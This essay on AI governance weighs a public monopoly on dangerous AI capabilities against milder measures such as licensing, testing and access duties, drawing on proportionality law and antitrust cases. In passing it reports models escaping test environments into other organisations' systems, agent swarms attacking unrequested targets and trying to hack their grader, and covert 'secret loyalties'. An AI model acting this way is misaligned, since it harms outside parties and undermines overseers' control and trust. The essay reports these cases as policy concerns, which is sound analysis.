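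Writers with different politics share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Public ownership would not necessarily solve the problem. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that a government owning shares in AI companies would have a financial reason to loosen the rules for them and suppress their competitors.

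A rule that benefits big laboratories can be worth having even if Sacks is right about the companies' motives. VandeHei and Allen mention the usual safety argument against exempting small models, which is that people can download and customise some of them until few safeguards remain. The monopoly's design also matters. If a public body held the capability and every company had to give it up, no company would gain a protected market. Companies might still compete to become the holder's contractor, and the contractor would then have a strong reason to lobby for a wider mandate. Intelsat for AGI would face this problem because it would hire developers.

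### When nobody outside can reverse it

The administration lifted the export order on Anthropic's models after less than three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that the order was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Under a real monopoly people would have no such alternative, so that pressure to lift restrictions would be gone.

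Hadshar and Davidson make the fullest argument about this loss of outside pressure in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They conclude that merging Western AGI development into a single project is "probably net bad". A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could do the same. Its effects on the race with China and on security are unclear. Pooling chips might increase the American lead but might also prompt China to speed up. A single project would have more resources to protect its weights, but spies would try harder to steal them.

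Their deciding concern is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of several competitors would. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing, including *secret loyalties*, where someone builds an AI system to covertly serve them. The project would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker tools. It would also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Together these changes would make a coup, and even a permanent dictatorship, more likely.

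The founders could build in checks on the monopoly, but Hadshar and Davidson think these would be less robust than competition. The checks would be policies, which people can reverse, whereas a company that must keep its customers cannot simply decide to stop competing. They say they have seen no plan that comes close to sufficiently explaining what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had huge power.

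They call this a rough research note and stress that they could easily be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be made secure, or China would not speed up much, or someone will design checks that work. The danger from AI takeover or the spread of catastrophic technology might also outweigh the danger from concentrated power. They doubt that it does, but they haven't modelled the trade-off, and they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10 percent, lower than many people do. They also think that whether an arrangement is done well matters more than whether it has one project or several.

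Their assumption that racing between Western projects could feasibly be regulated looks weaker two years later. They had listed failure to regulate it as a way they might be wrong. By December 2026, VandeHei and Allen found a voluntary accord among the American laboratories but no new laws or real enforcement.

Hadshar and Davidson's argument also concerns all of AGI development. Under a monopoly on a short list of capabilities, other companies would keep selling general AI, so the public would keep most of its access and there would still be plenty of outside experts. How much of the danger remains depends on whether the listed capabilities give power over everything else. But the point about checks applies to any monopoly, and they suggest giving the project very little power from the outset, much as in the pre-training project.

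### Domination without interference

The objections so far predict that a sole holder will do something harmful. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom supports an objection that doesn't depend on that prediction. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will, whereas a common view holds that they are free as long as nobody actually interferes. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* compares choices to doors. If a doorkeeper can shut any door at will, a person gets through only because the doorkeeper allows it, even when every door is open. Pettit calls this *domination*. The traditional example is a slave with a kind master, who may never be interfered with and still isn't free.

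A sole holder of hacking tools that could break into any hospital, newspaper or bank would be such a doorkeeper. On Pettit's view, it would wrong people from its first day by making them less free, even if it never attacked anyone and its mandate never grew.

Some philosophers reply that domination is only an obscure name for the risk of interference. If they are right, this objection adds nothing to the earlier calculation, because the estimate of abuse already includes the monopoly's danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* answers for Pettit's side that a very benevolent master might be extremely unlikely to interfere, but a slave's freedom requires reducing the master's power over him.

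However, power can stop being domination without disappearing. The encyclopedia gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which has wide discretion but need not reduce anyone's freedom as long as it answers to publicly understood goals and limits on its methods. Philosophers disagree about what such control requires. On one account, effective rules known to everyone concerned must reliably constrain the power, even when circumstances change. A sole holder of a dangerous AI capability might meet this standard if its mandate were precise and public, but not if it were secret. On another account, the people affected must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly. By that standard, an American agency might avoid dominating Americans but still dominate everyone abroad whose systems it could break into.

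Advocates can also use the theory against the present arrangement, because Pettit counts private power as domination too. On his account, an employer that can dismiss workers at will dominates them even if it rarely does so. Anthropic alone decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies should not make such decisions unilaterally, though it also criticises the White House for intervening without specific authority. Competition reduces private domination somewhat, because a customer refused by one company can try another, but each additional supplier of a dangerous capability also adds to the risk of catastrophe. Pettit warns that a state strong enough to protect people from private domination is probably strong enough to dominate them. A public holder bound by rules that the people affected can enforce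 might therefore dominate them less than a few unregulated companies do, but more than companies competing under good laws would.

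## The case for the least restrictive measure that works

If companies competing under good laws would threaten people's freedom less than a public monopoly, advocates of a monopoly have to explain why good laws would not be enough. The least restrictive means rule places that burden on them. People who apply the rule accept that some AI capabilities could cause mass harm, and many of them want binding rules soon. But they would let a government create a sole holder of those capabilities only after it had shown that disclosure, testing, licensing and similar measures would fail.

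### The four steps of proportionality

The rule comes from constitutional and human-rights law, where judges use it to decide whether a government may restrict a freedom. German courts, the EU's courts and the European Court of Human Rights all use some version of the *proportionality* test. The full test has four steps, and a restriction has to pass all of them.

1. *Legitimate aim*: the restriction serves a purpose that a government may pursue, such as protecting lives. Sheltering a favoured company from competition doesn't count.
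2. *Suitability*: the restriction helps to achieve that aim, even if only partly.
3. *Necessity*: no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well.
4. *Balance*: the benefit is worth the harm to the people whose freedom shrinks.

A German case from 1958 is relevant to monopolies because it concerned a law that shut qualified people out of a trade. Bavaria had refused a pharmacist permission to open a shop, saying the area already had enough pharmacies. The state feared that with too many competitors, pharmacists would struggle to stay in business and start to neglect their duties. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down. It held that a legislature may impose a harsher kind of restriction only if it can show, with high probability, that a milder kind would not deal with the danger.

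Other courts apply the same test much less strictly. In 1990 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on giving hormones to livestock, reasoning that it should overturn farm policy measures only if they were "manifestly inappropriate". Whether a monopoly on AI passes the test could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

A measure fails the necessity step only if a less restrictive one would work "equally well", so a small difference in effectiveness can decide the result. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent with no rules, 0.6 percent with licensing and 0.5 percent with a monopoly. Licensing is slightly less effective, so the monopoly counts as necessary, and a court has to decide at the balance step whether the extra 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk justifies it. A government can also influence the result by how it states its aim. Licensing is enough if the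 aim is a risk below 1 percent, but hardly anything except the harshest measure is enough if the aim is the lowest possible risk.

The best-known guidance for emergencies is the Siracusa Principles, which legal experts wrote in Sicily in 1984. They explain when governments may limit or suspend rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. They aren't binding, but lawyers often cite them. Under the principles, the state must justify any limit or suspension, and must use ordinary measures where those would be adequate. A suspension of rights may be only as severe, long and geographically wide as the emergency strictly requires, and the legislature must review it promptly and regularly.

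One of the principles is awkward for advocates of a monopoly because it requires emergency measures to respond to an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", and the fear of a potential danger is not enough. But this requirement applies only to measures that suspend rights, so a monopoly that stayed within the ordinary limits on rights would not have to meet it.

In the United States the nearest equivalent is *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited sexual cable channels to night hours if operators could not fully scramble them. Households could already ask their operator to block a channel, and the government had not proved that this would be ineffective.

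Strict scrutiny protects fundamental rights such as free speech. Courts uphold ordinary business regulation if the legislature had any rational basis for it, and they rarely find that it had none. An American company forced to surrender a hacking model would therefore benefit from strict scrutiny only if judges treated the model, or its publication, as speech.

### Bomb design and encryption code in court

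Two American court cases show how judges have treated government attempts to stop the spread of dangerous technical knowledge. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made such information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it.

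Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide. He suggested that a panel of mediators work out which passages to remove, and the magazine refused. Warren then barred it from publishing the technical parts. He reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but that a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

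The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the information in the article. The government dropped the case, the magazine published the article, and no higher court ruled on the merits. Even if Warren's reasoning was sound, the restriction by then failed the suitability step because it no longer kept anything secret.

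In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method he had written. The State Department told him it was a munition and he needed an export licence. He sued, and in 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It also held that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained publication, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants had no firm deadline for a final answer, and courts could not review a refusal.

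The export rules also exempted printed code, so anyone abroad could have bought a book and typed the program in. The court's decision never became a lasting precedent, because a larger panel withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

Both cases support the argument for milder measures, but neither fits AI exactly. A reader of Morland's article who wanted to build a hydrogen bomb still needed an atomic bomb to set it off, and therefore plutonium or enriched uranium. Someone with the weights of a hacking model needs only computers to run it, so keeping the weights secret matters more. The judges in *Bernstein* ruled only on source code that people read. Hardly anyone reads weights to learn an idea, so a company would probably find it harder to argue that they are speech. *Bernstein*'s implications for licences matter more. A licence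 is milder than a monopoly in principle, but an applicant may be no better off if officials can refuse it without reasons, deadlines or appeal.

### Eight measures in order of severity

The necessity step requires a list of alternatives. The table lists eight, ordered by how much a developer would lose under each. The example is autonomous network intrusion, an AI system's ability to break into a defended computer network without human help.

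| Measure | What the law would require | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish their safety tests and report incidents | Anyone can still build and sell the capability |
| Testing | Outside evaluators measure the capability before release | The developer can release the model whatever the result |
| Customer checks | Sellers verify who uses the hacking functions and why | Thieves and buyers with false identities get through |
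| Staged release | Defenders get the model some time before the public | Some defenders repair their systems too slowly |
| Licence | Only developers who meet security and safety conditions may build or sell it | Every additional licensee is another possible source of theft or accident |
| Power to block | A government can stop a particular release or training run | Officials may learn of the danger too late, or block for political reasons |
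| Public monopoly | Only one public body may hold the capability | The body may misuse it or lose it |
| Ban | Nobody may hold it | Defenders lose it too, while secret developers don't |

The order would change if the measures were ranked by how much they concentrate power. A ban is harsher than a monopoly for everyone who wants the capability, but it leaves nobody legally able to break into every hospital and bank. Governments can also combine measures, so a fair necessity test compares the monopoly with the best combination.

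### What governments and companies have adopted

Almost every measure adopted in the United States by December 2026 was near the top of the table. California's SB 53, which is in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure. Amodei supported them in 2025 and early 2026, arguing that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take.

The main federal measure is an executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to help decide which models have hacking abilities serious enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states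 that nothing in the section setting out these arrangements authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

On paper, the order combines voluntary testing with voluntary staged release, but within weeks the scheme had become close to compulsory, as critics of government control complain. The order also shares a weakness with the rules in *Bernstein*. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, points out that the order doesn't define the standard for designating a model, so developers have little chance of challenging a decision based on a classified record.

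The White House accord of 29 September asks for more but compels nothing. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, frontier developers are to have four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use
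- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Companies should also make sure their models don't unintentionally hack other systems. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got from test environments onto the internet and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

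Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The text says that later laws might make sense. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord is evidence of what companies are willing to promise, but it can't show whether compulsory audits would work, since a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

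### Harsher measures still on paper

In June, OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation that would make testing compulsory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews each provision. A government centre would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the rule would bind companies only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. Because there are about five frontier laboratories, a government-run service might be quicker and more independent than the new industry of private assessors that OpenAI has in mind.

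In his June essay, Amodei proposes giving the government a limited power to block dangerous AI. Officials could use it only for the four risk areas he names, only after a third party had assessed the model, and only with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Either a public agency or private evaluators under government inspection could do the testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

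Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) deals with the period before a model is finished. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, as bank supervisors sometimes do, with roughly the access of an employee, and check training as well as completed models. The next steps would be common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as it can be verified. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others.

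In November, Amodei outlined a law that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the overall pace of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen, and the government could block training as well as release. Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

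Dario Amodei also wants to keep two milder controls alongside the new ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, agrees on both points.

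In under two years, Amodei moved from proposing disclosure to proposing compulsory testing with a power to block releases, and then a power to block training as well. At each stage his reason was that the risks had become clearer or nearer. The least restrictive means rule works more or less this way when someone follows it in good faith. The process is also slow, since none of his federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

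### Making the world harder to damage

The measures discussed so far all restrict AI developers or their customers. *Resilience* instead means preparing society so that misuse does less damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want protection in addition to training models to behave well and keeping them from people who would misuse them. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, which plans to measure specific harms and propose ways to strengthen institutions.

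The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues more directly against monopolies. They argue that attempts to confine powerful AI to a few actors are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. If everyone relies on the same model, for instance, a flaw in it affects everyone at once. They would put the main defences where the harm happens. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look at the sender and the links.

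The June executive order includes resilience measures that restrict nobody. It sets up a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. Agencies must also help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, sometimes including covered frontier models.

Resilience is the mildest option because it takes nothing away from anyone, and it still helps if the capability leaks, but it is slow to build. Kapoor and colleagues themselves believe that organisations change more slowly than technology. That is reassuring about the pace at which AI will transform the economy, but it also suggests that a small hospital will be slow to replace its old software. They acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time, so someone who accepts all of their premises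 could still favour a temporary restriction while defenders catch up.

### Network intrusion through all four steps

A monopoly on autonomous network intrusion clearly has a legitimate aim, because an attack that shut down hospitals or power grids could kill people. Governments already punish hacking to prevent less serious harm.

Suitability is less certain. A monopoly has to reduce the number of people who can use the capability, but open-weight models were less than a year behind the frontier on hacking tasks in 2025. If developers in one country keep releasing such models, a monopoly in another country delays the spread by months at most. The monopoly could still count as suitable, because a suitable measure only has to help, and a few months may be useful to people fixing software.

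The difficult step is showing that a monopoly is necessary. Customer checks would stop many casual attackers, staged release would give defenders time, and a licence could require strong protection for the model weights. But these measures mostly deal with models that companies sell, and the incidents that worried Amodei in September happened before that stage. His main example is a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

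A government that can only block releases could not prevent this. It would need rules for training and testing, such as isolated test environments, embedded evaluators and the power to stop a training run. These measures are milder than a monopoly, and a sole holder would need them too, since its own agents could escape from a test in the same way. A monopoly would also limit such tests to one organisation.

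That addition is smaller than the earlier comparison of ten holders with one suggests. The comparison gave the monopoly an advantage of about 20 percentage points over five years, but it assumed that the ten were under no new rules. Suppose licences, inspections and embedded evaluators cut each holder's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. The chance of a catastrophe over five years is then 4.9 percent with ten holders and 0.5 percent with a sole holder under the same rules. The monopoly therefore prevents about 4.4 percentage points of risk instead of about 20. If its abuse would be ten times as harmful as the catastrophe, the monopoly fails the balance step once it adds about 0.44 percentage points to the risk of abuse.

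Software companies that use such models to check their own code would also lose something. On these invented numbers, the monopoly does not clearly pass. It might pass if the rules were weaker or if holders evaded them. A fivefold cut in risk is a lot to expect from measures that no government has yet enforced.

### When the evidence arrives too late

A necessity test seems to require proof that milder measures have failed, but when a capability could cause a catastrophe, that failure may be the catastrophe itself. Amodei mentions a general version of this problem, the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which people find it hard to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

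Courts have already considered how much evidence a precaution requires. In 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef because of mad cow disease, while scientists were still unsure how dangerous the disease was to people. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998 and held that institutions may act before the reality and seriousness of a health risk are fully apparent. In 2002, in a case about antibiotics in animal feed, an EU court added that a precaution can't be based on a purely hypothetical risk. A government can therefore show that a measure is necessary before the harm occurs, but it needs some evidence of the risk.

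How much evidence the government needs to justify a restriction depends on the stakes. Suppose a restriction costs C a year and would fully prevent a loss L that milder measures would allow with yearly probability p. The restriction is worth having if p × L > C, or p > C/L. If it costs $20 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, p only has to exceed 1 percent. Requiring the government to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not would be far too strict.

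The formula has a bad history, though. In 1950 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that courts weigh "the gravity of the 'evil', discounted by its improbability" against the damage to free speech. The Supreme Court adopted this test the next year when it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. If L is large enough, a tiny p justifies almost anything, and officials are tempted to name a very large L. In 1969 the court abandoned the test in cases about advocating lawbreaking. Since then, the government has been able to punish such speech only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

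Defenders of milder measures have a better answer than waiting, which is for a legislature to decide in advance which test results trigger which measure and who has to prove what. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in November, under which laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before AI crossed each new threshold of ability. Drug manufacturers already have to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If a developer has to prove safety, a lack of evidence delays the developer instead of the government. Microsoft's framework applies the same idea to governments by authorising increasingly strict measures in advance.

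This answer works only for what people can measure. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself, and that OpenAI's June plan never defines the "severe risk" that several of its rules depend on. Amodei reports a similar problem with Anthropic's own voluntary policies. He writes that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that matter little can end up taking 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Such mistakes will be much harder to fix in a statute than in a company's policy.

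Network intrusion suits fixed thresholds comparatively well because evaluators can watch whether a model gets into a test network, but the thresholds would have to trigger measures quickly. Models went from the AI Security Institute's easy test network to its hardened one between April and December 2026, and a legislature that began debating licensing in April could easily still have been debating it in December. An automatic trigger avoids that delay but gives great power to whoever runs the test. If the NSA alone set a classified threshold, outsiders could not tell whether a model had crossed it.

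### What would show that milder measures are insufficient

Some failures would be evidence for a monopoly, and others would be evidence only for better rules. Weak results from the September accord would count against voluntary promises but would be little evidence about compulsory inspection. Advocates of a monopoly might answer that compulsory measures are unavailable if legislators won't pass them. Legislators may become more willing, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Even if they don't, legislators who refuse to license AI companies seem unlikely to take the capability away from them altogether.

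Better evidence that a monopoly is necessary would come from companies under binding rules. The case would be much stronger if several licensed developers met demanding security conditions and passed their inspections but still had their model weights stolen, and if security experts also judged that a government could protect one site much better than ten. It would also be stronger if embedded evaluators repeatedly reported dangerous training runs and the authorities could not stop them in time, or if companies kept cutting corners under pressure from rivals despite heavy penalties.

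Staged release can also fail because repairs take too long. If open-weight models reproduce a new hacking ability after eight months and important networks need twelve months to repair the flaws it exposes, staged release leaves them vulnerable for at least four months. A government could identify such a gap in advance from exercises and records of past repairs. But the gap would support a monopoly only if the monopoly could hold back the open-weight models. If they came from developers outside its reach, the networks would be just as vulnerable, and the government would do better to spend its money on faster repairs.

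## The case for a sole holder with a duty to give access

People who repair software have to find its flaws first, so a monopoly on flaw-finding AI could slow the repairs it is meant to allow time for. Some people would therefore accept a sole holder only if the law made it serve qualified users on fair and equal terms. They compare it to a railway or a power company. Building a second set of tracks or wires was often too expensive, so legislators let one company operate alone and regulated how it treated its customers.

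This *access duty* remedies unfair exclusion and high prices. It does not stop the sole holder from breaking into other people's systems, so anyone who fears that will want other safeguards.

### Railways, power companies and bottlenecks

*Common carriage* requires a business to serve everyone on equal terms. A common carrier can charge more for a heavier load, but it can't charge one customer more than another for the same service. English judges long ago applied the rule to innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers, who had to take anyone willing to pay a reasonable price. In 1887 the US Congress passed similar rules for railways, which had been giving secret discounts to favoured customers.

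*Public-utility regulation* controls more of the business. A commission approves an electricity company's prices, checks the quality of its service and makes it supply everyone in its area. The usual price formula is R = E + rB, where R is the yearly revenue the company may collect, E its running expenses, B the capital it has invested and r the permitted rate of return. If a body that scans software for flaws had yearly expenses of $60 million, $400 million invested and a permitted return of 8 percent, it could collect $92 million a year, or $92 a scan for a million scans.

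The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that a company regulated under this formula may profit by investing more than it needs, because its permitted revenue rises with its capital. A privately owned sole holder would therefore have a reason to keep asking for more computing power, which is one way a narrow monopoly might start to widen. Alfred Kahn's warning about capture also applies here, since he had price-setting commissions in mind.

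Under the *essential facilities* doctrine in antitrust (competition) law, a monopolist must share a bottleneck, such as the only bridge into a city, with competitors who can't build their own. A company that wanted to sell software scans in competition with the sole holder would rely on this doctrine. A hospital that wants its own software scanned is only a customer, so it would rely on common carriage or utility regulation.

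### How courts decide who must share

The best-known American test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls and needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. AT&T had refused adequate connections, and was appealing against a judgment of $1.8 billion. Stanford University's *The AT&T Breakup* lists the four things a competitor has to prove:

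1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. The competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has refused to let the competitor use it.
4. Providing access is feasible, or the monopolist has no legitimate business reason to refuse.

MCI won on this point, though the court ordered a new trial on the damages.

The EU's test is harder to pass. In the European Court of Justice's *Oscar Bronner* (1998), the publisher of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, which had 3.6 percent of national circulation, had offered to pay to join the country's only nationwide home-delivery scheme. The scheme belonged to Mediaprint, whose two papers had 46.8 percent. The court held that a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, it has no objective justification, and the service is indispensable because no actual or potential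 substitute exists. *Der Standard* could still be sold by post and in shops and kiosks, even if these were worse than home delivery. It was not enough for the publisher to show that its paper was too small to afford its own scheme. It would have had to show that a second scheme would be unprofitable even for papers with a circulation like Mediaprint's.

The court has since relaxed the rule for some digital platforms. Google had refused to make its system for using phone apps in cars, Android Auto, compatible with an app for electric-car drivers. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, explains that such a refusal can be abusive even when access is not indispensable. But the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) allows a refusal where access would compromise the platform's security or integrity.

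A sole holder's rival would easily pass the duplication parts of these tests, because the law would forbid anyone else to build the capability. The case would depend on whether the holder had a good reason to refuse access. Safety is an obvious reason to give, and judges are not well placed to check that claim.

The US Supreme Court has more general doubts about forced sharing. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), a New York law firm that bought its phone service from AT&T complained that Verizon filled rivals' orders late or not at all. The court rejected the claim, reasoning that forced sharing might discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing, would make judges act as "central planners" who set prices and quantities, and might help competitors collude. It also said that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine,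 and it neither adopted nor repudiated the doctrine in this case.

Hovenkamp writes in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* that American courts have substantially narrowed the duty to deal in recent decades, and that the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon has started a debate about reviving it. Nikolas Guggenberger supports reviving it. He argues in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* that the usual objections, including that courts can't administer the doctrine and that it entrenches monopolies, rest on misconceptions.

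*Trinko* is less of an obstacle to a limited monopoly than it looks, because the court objected to judges adding a duty of their own. Congress had already required Verizon to share its network, and regulators had already made it pay $10 million to competitors and $3 million to the Treasury. The court thought this made an antitrust remedy unnecessary. So legislators who want an access duty should write it into the mandate and empower a regulator to enforce it, rather than expect excluded users to win in court. The worry that forced sharing discourages investment is also weaker when a statute created the monopoly, though a contractor that had paid to develop the model could fairly raise it.

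Advocates of a consortium can cite a footnote in *Trinko*. The court says there that when several companies control a facility together, a judge can order them to admit an outsider on equal terms without having to work out a market price.

### Narechania and Sitaraman's programme

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have done the most to apply these older rules to AI. They describe the industry as a stack of layers, from chips through cloud computing and models to applications. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they warn that concentration in these layers can discourage investment and innovation, harm users and threaten national security.

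*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) sets out the full argument and takes much of its programme from the law of railways and utilities. *Structural separation* would stop a company that controls one layer from competing in the next, just as a railway's owner might be barred from owning a coal mine that ships by rail. Non-discrimination rules would require the company to treat all customers alike. A *public option*, such as government-supplied computing power, would give people an alternative to private companies.

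The two professors want to reduce the power of dominant companies, so they are unlikely to support creating a monopoly, but their tools show how a law could restrain one. Structural separation would be especially useful, because a sole holder that could not sell ordinary AI would have no commercial reason to withhold its scanning service from companies that do.

It is less clear whether AI tends towards monopoly anyway. *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a summary of an interview with Narechania, describes how rising development costs leave fewer companies able to compete. The market might end up as a *natural monopoly*, which one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. But Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* returned to the subject after DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, matched or beat much larger American companies with a fraction of their resources. A market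 that a small newcomer can enter doesn't look much like a natural monopoly, so the case for a limited monopoly would have to rest on safety instead.

### Serving some people and refusing others

A duty to serve everyone would defeat the purpose of a limited monopoly. If the sole holder of a hacking model had to accept every order, the holder would have to break into a hospital's computers for anyone who paid.

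Common carriage has always had exceptions. A carrier could turn customers away when the coach was full or refuse dangerous goods. But regulators can read these exceptions narrowly. In 2009 the US rail regulator ruled that Union Pacific had to quote prices for carrying chlorine, a poisonous gas, on long routes that the railway wanted to avoid. Chlorine is mainly dangerous if the train crashes, whereas a customer may misuse a hacking model, so the duty to give access has to depend on who is asking and what they want to do.

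The holder therefore has to screen applicants, and it will make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people and organisations apply and 100 of them are criminals. If the holder wrongly accepts 5 percent of the criminals and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the honest applicants, it lets in 5 criminals and turns away 495 honest applicants. An appeal could help most of the 495. But if the 95 refused criminals also appealed and one in ten succeeded, the number of criminals with access would rise from 5 to about 15. These invented numbers illustrate why an appeal body for this service can't simply give applicants the benefit of the doubt.

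A *qualified* access duty is meant to keep the fairness of common carriage while letting the holder refuse dangerous customers. The holder would publish its criteria and could refuse only applicants that did not meet them. To have software scanned, an applicant might have to prove its identity, show that it owns the software or has the owner's permission, and show that it can keep the findings secret. The holder could not refuse an applicant for being foreign or a competitor.

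The holder would have to explain each refusal in writing by a fixed deadline, and someone independent of the holder would hear appeals. Detailed explanations are a security risk, because a criminal can learn from them what to fake next time. British courts sometimes handle secret evidence by appointing *special advocates*, security-cleared lawyers who can see the evidence and argue for a person without revealing it to them. An appeal body could also appoint such advocates, although applicants would still struggle to answer evidence they had never seen. A regulator would set the prices for access, perhaps with lower rates for hospitals and volunteer software projects.

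Finally, the holder would keep the weights and deliver only results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access to a model can try to steer it towards harm, but one who receives only a patch or a security alert can do much less. Since August, Anthropic has offered its business customers code scans by Mythos 5. They receive the type and severity of each flaw and a suggested fix, but no direct access to the model.

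Some risk would remain because many programs share the same open-source components. An attacker could submit one of these components as its own code and receive a list of flaws that also affect other programs that use it. The holder would have to recognise such components and send the findings to their maintainers.

### A hospital, a foreign bank and a rival AI firm

A small hospital that asks for a scan of its patient-record system can easily prove its identity, but it probably bought the software and may have neither the source code nor the right to test it. The supplier would have to give permission or ask for the scan itself.

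The hospital might also fail the security conditions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules for access to the company's less restricted models. Even in the lowest tier, an organisation must require a second proof of identity besides a password and replace its access keys at least every seven days. These rules make sense, but they could exclude the organisations that most need help. Anthropic allows one way round this. An approved security firm can run the model for a client, as long as it hands over only finished work that its staff have reviewed. A regulator could require a sole holder to offer such a service itself.

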